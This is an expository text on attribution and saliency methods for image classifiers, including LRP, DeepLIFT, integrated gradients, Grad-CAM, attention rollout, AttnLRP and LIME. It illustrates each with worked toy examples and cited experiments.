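Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also divide up a score, but they do it in one backward pass through the network. LRP starts with the class score itself, which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and hands it down layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues analyse a common version, ε-LRP, whose rule is

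Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ)] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and bⱼ is unit j's constant. Each unit i receives a share of j's relevance proportional to what it fed into j. A tiny number ε, left out here, keeps the denominator away from zero.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the rule is equivalent to backpropagating with the ratio of output to input in place of the slope at each nonlinear unit, then multiplying the result by the input. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as its slope. So in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP is gradient times input, whether or not the network has constants. On the toy image it therefore gives (0, 0, 0), and all 1.5 points of relevance are assigned to the network's constants.

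DeepLIFT measures every unit against its activation on a reference image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replace the slope of each nonlinear unit with a multiplier:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each nonlinear unit a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Both changes are measured between the reference and the image. The multipliers combine through the network as slopes do under the chain rule. A pixel's contribution is its combined multiplier times the difference between its values in the image and the reference.

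Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the rule with 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the same function as the toy classifier's stroke. Between black and the image (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1 / −2, or 0.5. The minus sign before the ReLU cancels the one before each pixel, so each pixel gets 0.5. This matches integrated gradients and takes only one backward pass.

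Measuring differences from a reference also avoids sudden jumps in the contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU that switches on when its input passes 10. When the input is just above 10, the output is close to zero, but gradient times input assigns a contribution of slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias term. DeepLIFT assigns the input a contribution equal to the small output.

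Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients. They found the approximation good for most of the networks they tried, especially simple ones, but it failed for networks that multiply activations together, where DeepLIFT is not even complete.

### When the wiring changes the map

The average slope of a chain of steps isn't in general the product of the average slopes of the steps. That is why DeepLIFT can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a pair of them:

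- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, both output 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. In the first, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credit passing through it. In the second, credit passes through the outer ReLU unchanged, and the inner ReLU reduces the credit of x₁ from 3 to 2.

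Whether LRP passes this test depends on the version. On a ReLU network, the ε rule above is equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function, so it can't fail. A variant that assigns no contribution to the constants gives the same conflicting results as DeepLIFT here.

One popular variant, the z⁺ rule, passes relevance only to units that made a positive contribution. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows how this can fail in networks where some regions of the image have no connection to the score. The paper adds a layer in which contributions from these regions enter and then cancel, which leaves the network's function unchanged. But the z⁺ rule drops the negative contribution in each cancelling pair, so nearly all the attribution moves to regions that cannot affect the score.

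Products are also a problem, because LRP's attributions can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) uses the function x₁x₂x₃ with an output of 24, and LRP's usual rule for a multiplication, which splits relevance equally between the two factors. If the network computes (x₁x₂) first and then multiplies by x₃, the attributions are (6, 6, 12). If it computes (x₂x₃) first, they are (12, 6, 6). The example is relevant to real models because transformers multiply activations in every attention layer.

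Defenders of LRP reply that the network's structure is part of what they want to explain. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), a paper from LRP's developers, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues point out that propagation methods treat a prediction as messages passed through a network, so its structure affects the result by design. They accept that some structural differences are accidental, and they remove these before computing the map. The main source of these differences is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. After training, it only multiplies by a fixed number and adds another, so it can be merged with a neighbouring layer without changing the output. Pahde and colleagues call this canonization and found it generally beneficial across several common architectures, though the size of the effect varied with the measure of quality.

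I think the reply is half right. If two students reach the same answer by different methods, descriptions of how they worked should differ. But a heatmap over pixels doesn't show the method, so a user who sees that one region got more credit than another will take it as a fact about the image and the score. Canonization removes only the arbitrary differences in wiring that somebody has identified.

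### The choice of reference

With white, (1, 1, 1), as the reference for the toy image, only the third pixel has to change, from 1 to 0. Its gradient is −0.5 throughout the change, so the attribution is (0, 0, 0.5). With black as the reference, it was (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both maps are complete, because their attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score, which is 1 for black and 0.5 for white. The maps have no highlighted pixel in common, although the model, image and method are the same.

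Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that equals the reference always gets zero attribution, however the network uses it. The same holds for DeepLIFT, and for every path on which each pixel's value moves in only one direction from the reference to the image. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose pixels get no credit when the reference is black. Sturmfels and colleagues found that a black reference left out the black parts of a killer whale. They also describe a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If zero stands for "missing", a true reading of zero gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

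When the reference image is black, black pixels get no credit. This is appropriate if black stands for an absent feature, but black can also be an object's actual colour, and a network can't distinguish the two.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that scores close to zero and carries no signal. In the toy classifier, these criteria conflict. The only image with a score of zero is (0, 0, 1), the negative of the image being explained, and a negative carries all the information in the original.

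An array of zeros is a black reference image only if the network's inputs encode black as zero. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network for handwritten digits, subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The adjusted network had the same weights and predictions as the original. Plain gradients stayed the same, but gradient times input changed. Integrated gradients with an array of zeros as the reference also changed, because zero meant black in the original network and white in the adjusted one. When the reference was the darkest value in the data, integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks.

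Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with compensating constants, and the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients map for every reference they tried. This objection is weaker than it looks, because adding the same pattern to the reference leaves every difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ unchanged, and therefore the map too. The experiment shows that a reference has to be a particular picture, converted along with the images, and not a fixed number. This matters in practice because many image pipelines first subtract the average colour, and an array of zeros then represents a muddy grey.

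### Other references and other paths

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a single colour. The toy classifier shows how far apart they can be:

| Reference | Its score | Attribution for (1, 1, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| White | 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Average over black and white | 0.75 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Most distant image, (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
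| Fully blurred image, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | 1.17 | (0, 0, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| Average over uniformly random images | 1.08 | (0.08, 0.08, 0.25) | 0.42 |

The most distant reference image sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so no pixel gets a contribution of zero merely because its colour matches the reference. But the result resembles a photographic negative of the original, so it is a poor stand-in for an image with nothing there.

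Blurring the image is closer to what people mean by missing information, but it biases the attributions towards fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred. In the toy case, the stroke receives zero attribution because it is still bright enough to reach the cap after blurring.

A random image can match the real one at some pixels by chance, and those pixels are then missing from the map. Averaging over many random references fixes this but takes more computation, and the map still depends on the type of reference. In the toy case, two random grey pixels add up to more than 1 half the time, and the stroke then gets no credit because it has already reached the cap at the start of the path. On average, each stroke pixel gets a third of the credit of the dark pixel, which got none with a black reference.

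Expected gradients instead draws its references from the training images. These are real photographs, although the blends between two photographs are not. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum converges more slowly than with one fixed reference. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. This is understandable, because the background usually differs between two photographs and any difference can receive credit.

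Sturmfels and colleagues compared the references by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measuring how far the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did best on most of these tests, but the blurred reference did equally well when "removing" a pixel meant blurring it. Whatever replaces a removed pixel also acts as a reference, so the test may favour methods that use the same one. They drew no conclusion about which reference is best.

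*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem arises even for a linear model. If removing a pixel sets it to zero, the score changes by the pixel's weight times its value, and integrated gradients gives the best possible ranking. If removal adds random noise instead, the expected change depends on the weight alone, and the plain gradient gives the best ranking.

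They also tested existing fill values and found none that removed information without producing off-distribution images. Fills that removed more information made the images less like anything the network had seen, and using a model to paint in plausible content didn't avoid this trade-off. For most fills, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the fill. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off, but the reference image then differs for each network, which makes maps from two networks harder to compare.

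The other option is to change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the network and brings in the least important pixels first. In an example with a flower pot, the map had less noise outside the pot. But a path that depends on the network loses linearity, because the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the path for either one. It also doesn't help with the blackbird, whose black pixels still don't change between the black reference and the photograph. Another variant starts from a blurred copy and sharpens it step by step, so the intermediate images are blurry photographs instead of dim ones.

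Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against, and try several references if the answer is unclear. For handwritten digits on a black background, black is an easy choice. Photographs usually have no such default, and Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the reference and the path with every map. Without those details, a reader of the toy classifier's map couldn't tell whether a stroke was blank because it was irrelevant or only because the reference was white.

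## Grad-CAM and heatmaps for transformers

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient all trace the class score back to individual pixels. Grad-CAM traces it back only to a late layer of the network, which makes its map less detailed but more clearly dependent on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the classes "boxer" and "tiger cat", while Grad-CAM highlighted the dog for the first and the cat for the second.

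The choice of layer is a compromise between spatial detail and information about objects. In a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Early filters respond to small local patterns and later ones to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. The fully connected layers that often follow don't preserve the grid, so the last convolutional layer is the latest one that has both positions and information about objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers located the cat progressively less well.

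### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only for networks that end in global average pooling, a step that averages each feature map down to one number. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. With Aᵏ for feature map k, Z for its number of cells and wₖ for its weight, and leaving out the constant,

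score = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

The sum in brackets on the right is the value of the CAM heatmap at cell (i, j), so the map divides the score exactly among the cells. But popular networks of the time, such as VGG, ended in fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Grad-CAM needs no retraining. For a class with score y, it works as follows:

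1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradient over the cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results, Σₖ αₖAᵏ.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
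6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The ReLU discards every cell where evidence against the class outweighs evidence for it. In a picture with several objects, such cells often lie on the other objects, so dropping them helps locate the right one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, someone who wants to know why a score was not higher needs the discarded cells. Selvaraju and colleagues recover them by reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging, which highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

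Software usually also rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so its brightness doesn't show how high the score is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the dog and cat imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They count this as robustness, which is reasonable for locating objects, but it is more worrying in an explanation because the network had all but ruled out "tiger cat".

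### What averaging the gradient does

The three-pixel classifier has no convolutional layer, but we can treat its image (1, 1, 0) as a single feature map. The gradient of the score with respect to this map is (0, 0, −0.5), which averages to −1/6. Multiplying the image by this weight gives (−1/6, −1/6, 0), and the ReLU then sets every value to zero, so the map is blank. Before the ReLU, the averaging moved the dark pixel's negative gradient onto the bright stroke, even though the score does not react to the stroke.

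A feature map with two rows and two columns shows how this can produce a false highlight:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (feature map × average gradient of 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM (feature map × gradient, cell by cell) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is sensitive only to the bottom right, where the feature map is inactive, but Grad-CAM highlights the top left. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes this flaw and proposes HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell of the feature map by its own gradient instead of an average gradient. This is gradient times input, applied to a late layer instead of the pixels.

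If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM cells add up to the class score minus a constant. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee with several fully connected layers, as in VGG. ResNets and DenseNets normally apply global average pooling after the last convolutional layer, which makes the gradient the same in every cell of a feature map. Averaging the gradient, as Grad-CAM does, then changes nothing at that layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Elsewhere the averaging can matter a good deal. When explaining lung findings from one chest CT network, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

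People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, though Grad-CAM's are less accurate. Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet so that the two methods would give different maps, and showed crowd workers both maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong measure of an explanation, because if a network recognises trains by their tracks, its map should highlight the tracks.

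Even HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells in a late layer, not to locations in the image. Convolutions mix neighbouring positions, so a cell depends on a larger area of the image than the square it covers in the heatmap.

### Patches and attention

A vision transformer has a grid too, formed by its image patches. These are square, commonly 16 pixels wide, and the network turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a classification token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, set out how the tokens then mix. In every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses these to add up the values:

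A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

Several such calculations, called heads, run in parallel. A small network then processes each token separately. Skip connections add each step's input to its output. At the end, a linear classifier computes all the class scores from the classification token alone.

Because of this last step, the final patch tokens don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map based on them would be blank. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) therefore applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer. Grad-CAM is still used for transformers, for example in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), which compares seven kinds of heatmap on breast MRI.

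The attention weights can be drawn as a heatmap, because the classification token has one weight for each patch, but the map is the same for "cat" as for "dog". The network computes the weights before it has any class scores, and all the scores depend on the same weights. A weight also measures only how much of a patch's value enters the sum, not how that value affects a score. Suppose a patch with a weight of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the cat score and nothing to the dog score, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the dog score and nothing to the cat score. The heatmap highlights the first patch for both classes, even though only the second patch raises the dog score.

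| | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to "cat" | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

An attention map highlights the first patch for both classes, although the dog score comes entirely from the second.

A further problem is that each token in the later layers already contains information from many patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace that information back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, replaces the averaged matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers. A patch's final value is the sum over all paths from the patch to the classification token, with the weights multiplied along each path.

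Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for attention in the last layer. But for a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with the input gradients was 0.13, barely above the 0.09 for raw attention.

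Rollout still ignores the values and the class, and it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends it as a close readout of how the network routes information to the classification token. That fairly describes what rollout approximates, but as the two-patch example shows, a patch that supplies most of the information can still contribute nothing to the class score.

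### Bringing the class back in

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight. In the two-patch example, the gradients for "dog" are 0 and 5, so the products are 0 and 0.5, which are the correct contributions. Chefer and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with LRP's relevance R in place of the attention weights. For each layer they compute

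Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

and multiply these matrices across layers as in rollout. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero, so this method discards evidence against the class much as Grad-CAM does. In photographs with two objects, it produced a separate map for each. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that the product of relevance and gradient is closer to a squared relevance than to a share of the score.

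AttnLRP instead extends LRP to the whole attention calculation. At the product AV, it uses LRP's usual equal split between the two factors. For "dog", the second patch's value gets 0.25 and its attention weight gets the other 0.25, which continues back through the softmax by the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Here xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ is the corresponding output and R′ᵢ is the relevance of that output. A hidden constant absorbs the remaining relevance. The relevance then reaches the queries and keys, so a patch can receive relevance for changing where the attention goes as well as for the content it supplies.

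Adding the same constant to every input of a softmax doesn't change the network's answer, but it can change the relevances that the softmax rule assigns. This weakness resembles the problem of choosing a reference image. For example, the inputs (2.2, 0) and (0, −2.2) differ by a constant 2.2, so both produce attention weights of about (0.9, 0.1). With relevances of (0, 0.25) at the output, the rule gives (−0.5, 0) for the first pair and (0, −0.5) for the second, which moves the negative relevance from one patch to the other.

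Other methods avoid the softmax by treating the attention weights as fixed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists two that send relevance only through the values, and *HiLRP* (2026) takes the same approach for a range of vision transformers. In the two-patch example, this gives the second patch the full 0.5 for "dog". However, because the weights are fixed, the map can't explain the attention pattern itself.

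LRP can propagate relevance all the way to the pixels, but for vision transformers the resulting heatmap is noisy. Achtibat and colleagues reduce the noise with a milder form of the z⁺ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions.

Jeanneret and colleagues changed the network instead. In their Hindered Transformer, patches never exchange information, and the classification token takes information from them without sending any back. The class score is then a sum of one term per patch, as in CAM, but the network loses some accuracy. The terms are not quite independent, because the softmax makes each patch's weight depend on the other patches.

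### One value for 256 pixels

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid. A heatmap on this grid has 196 values for 50,176 pixels, one for each 16-by-16 block. The last convolutional layer of VGG has the same resolution. GoogLeNet's original grid is 7 by 7, so each value covers a 32-by-32 block.

The maps look much finer than they are because software enlarges them by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. If two adjacent cells have values of 0 and 1, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5, even though the method never calculated a value for that pixel. A smooth contour around a dog's head therefore comes from the enlargement, and drawing the cells as flat squares would show the map's resolution more accurately.

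The coarse grid causes practical problems. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help train a segmentation network, the network missed some very thin bicycles, and they think the 14 by 14 grid may be the reason. Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet to have a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7, and its top-5 localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although it classified images slightly less accurately. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used Grad-CAM to check that a small network relied on the signing hand. Some of the signs differ only in the bend of one finger, and a coarse map is poorly suited to showing whether the network used the right finger.

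Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For the class "tiger cat", the result shows the animal's stripes. But guided backpropagation depends little on what a network has learned, so sharp stripes in the map are weak evidence that the network used them.

### Maps for generated text

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws a heatmap for each word a vision-language model generates. It multiplies each image patch's attention weight by the effect of the patch's value vector on the word's score, then adds the products over all heads and layers. This is the calculation from the two-patch example. It omits any contribution that reaches the word through other tokens, but it needs no extra pass through the model.

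A test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B compared the method with older ones, using 1,000 images from a captioning data set. It deleted the 30% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original answer, on a scale where the intact image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. A lower score means the deleted pixels mattered more to the answer.

| Method | Score after deletion |
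|---|---|
| Direct contributions (Gong and colleagues) | 50.3 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 |

When they instead restored the top 30% to a blank image, AttnLRP did slightly better than direct contributions. Grad-CAM did poorly in the deletion test, which suggests that its popularity for convolutional networks is little reason to choose it for these models.

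Some researchers now use the maps to change what a model writes. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while the model generates text to reduce invented details. Gong and colleagues used their maps in training. They collected 8,080 questions about images, each with a box around the relevant region, and rewarded the model for the share of the heatmap that fell inside the box. This improved the model's overall performance but made the map less useful as a check, because a heatmap inside the box is now partly a result of the reward. The model could still use the rest of the image through the indirect routes that the map leaves out.

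## LIME: a linear model fitted to masked images

Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation need access to the inside of a network, while occlusion needs only the output. Occlusion measures a region's importance by how much the score falls when that region is covered.

The three-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃), gives the image (1, 1, 0) a score of 1.5. Covering the pixels with black one at a time changes the score by (0, 0, 0), because either stroke pixel, x₁ or x₂, is enough to keep the score at 1.5, and the third pixel is already black. Covering both stroke pixels together would lower the score by 1, but with a real photograph nobody knows beforehand which regions to cover together. A photograph cut into 60 regions has 1,770 pairs of regions and about 10¹⁸ combinations in all, too many to try.

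Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found the same problem with text. They trained decision trees to judge book and DVD reviews, using at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features mattered. A procedure that removed features one at a time did poorly at finding them, because removing a single feature often didn't change the prediction. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which hides many features at once, found more than 90% of the features that mattered.

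### The algorithm

For an image, LIME works as follows:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw a random mask z, a list with a 1 for each superpixel to keep and a 0 for each one to hide.
3. Fill the hidden superpixels with some neutral colour, run the classifier on this masked image and record its output f(z).
4. Repeat many times, and give each masked image a weight π(z) that is larger the closer it is to the original.
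5. Fit a linear model g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d to the outputs. The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution of superpixel j.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the masked image and the original, π is the kernel, and σ is the kernel's width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues use the class probability as the output f, but the method works equally well on a class score.

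LIME also limits the number of superpixels in the explanation to K. It selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients with ordinary least squares. In one example, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME with K = 10 highlighted the fretboard. This makes the mistake understandable, much as the highlighted snow did in LIME's better-known explanation of a wolf classifier. Each Inception explanation took about ten minutes in 2016.

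### Eight masks

The toy example needs no random sampling because three pixels have only eight possible masks. Each pixel is its own superpixel, hidden pixels are filled with black, and all masks have equal weight. The third pixel is already black, so hiding it changes nothing.

| Stroke pixels kept | Score, with pixel 3 kept or hidden | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 1.75 |
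| Only the first | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Only the second | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The best linear model is 0.75 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0). LIME finds the stroke that occlusion missed. But the linear model is off by 0.25 on every mask, including the unmasked image, where it predicts 1.75 and the score is 1.5, because no weighted sum can represent "at least one of the two". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of the fit on the masked images and showing it to the user. Here the linear model accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the scores. A limit of K = 1 would make the explanation worse, since LIME would have to drop one of two identical pixels arbitrarily.

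Equal weights correspond to an infinitely wide kernel. If D² is the number of hidden pixels, the coefficient of each stroke pixel is 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)):

| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of each stroke pixel |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 |

As the kernel narrows, the intact image and the masks with one hidden pixel come to dominate the fit, and the coefficients approach the occlusion values, which are all zero here. A wide kernel measures a region's average effect when a random half of the others are missing. A narrow one measures its effect when everything else is in place. Both are reasonable things to want to know, so a user who sets the kernel width is choosing the question. (Another choice of weights turns the coefficients into the Shapley values that SHAP uses.)

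### With very many masks

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, worked out what LIME computes as the number of masks grows. They studied the standard software, which keeps each superpixel with probability one half and replaces the Lasso step with ridge regression, a fit with a penalty on large coefficients. They proved that, without this penalty, the coefficients converge to fixed values. Their bound on how many masks are enough grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, and exponentially as the kernel narrows. For 60 superpixels and the default width, it is about 10⁴⁰ masks, ignoring constants and the desired accuracy, while the software draws 1,000 by default. Far fewer than 10⁴⁰ are surely enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

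The fixed values themselves are more informative. For an infinitely wide kernel,

βⱼ = (average output with superpixel j visible) − (average output with superpixel j hidden)

For a stroke pixel in the toy example, this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui also show that the coefficients are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

They then tried the formula on a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels, then with a black fill and a wide kernel each of them gets 1/2^(p−1). (The paper's text has 1/2^p, but its formula gives twice that.) A shape cut into five pieces gets 1/16 for each piece and 5/16 in total, although the detector still outputs 1. So LIME is not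 complete in the way that integrated gradients is, and dividing the image into smaller superpixels can make an important object look unimportant.

For a model that is itself a weighted sum of pixels, the kernel width has no effect. If pixel u has weight λᵤ, value xᵤ and fill value rᵤ,

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ), over the pixels u in superpixel j

Integrated gradients gives the same result for such a model when summed over the superpixel, with the fill as the reference. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore replaced a network with a linear approximation, built from its average gradients between the photograph and the filled image, and predicted that LIME would roughly match the summed integrated gradients. They didn't prove this for networks in general, but tested it on 1,000 images from each of two data sets. They compared the top five superpixels from each method using the Jaccard index, which is the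 number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

Random choice would give about 0.05, so the link is real but weak for a modern network. The toy classifier makes the link look stronger than it is, because integrated gradients with a black reference also gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the stroke had three pixels and any one of them was enough, integrated gradients would give each pixel 1/3, while LIME with a wide kernel would give each 1/4.

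### Two runs, two explanations

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different explanations. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 masks, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was only about 0.4, so two runs typically shared about 11 of the 20. Fixing the seed would make the runs identical, but the explanation would still depend on which masks that seed produced.

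Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to the weights given to masked images. With 20 superpixels and this kernel, a mask that hides half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a mask that hides one has a weight of 10⁻⁷. The masked images then have almost no influence compared with the ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient towards zero. However, these figures take D² to be the number of hidden superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui describe a software default that uses the cosine distance between masks, with weights of exp(−D²/2ν²) and ν = 0.25. Under that formula, a half-hidden image has a weight of about 0.5. The same nominal width can therefore give masked images almost no weight or a substantial one, depending on how distance is measured, and I doubt that tiny weights explain the instability people see with the cosine kernel.

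GLIME, the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose, samples masks close to the original image, whereas LIME samples them anywhere and then gives the distant ones less weight. GLIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), and 200 to 400 masks were enough for stable results. But at a kernel width of σ = 0.25, it hides a superpixel only about once in nine million draws. In a run of 400 masks on a photograph with 60 superpixels, the chance of hiding anything would be about 0.3%. Explanations fitted to 400 copies of the intact photograph would agree perfectly but give the user no information, so stability at that width is poor evidence of quality. GLIME also needed fewer masks than LIME at wider kernels, which is more convincing evidence.

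Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image instead of masking it, so it needs no fill colour. It also gives a better local fit. But Tan and colleagues show that if every pixel is its own feature and there is no penalty, this version is the same as SmoothGrad. Its results are steadier than LIME's, but they measure sensitivity instead of the effect of masking. With a little noise, it would miss the stroke in the toy example, as SmoothGrad did.

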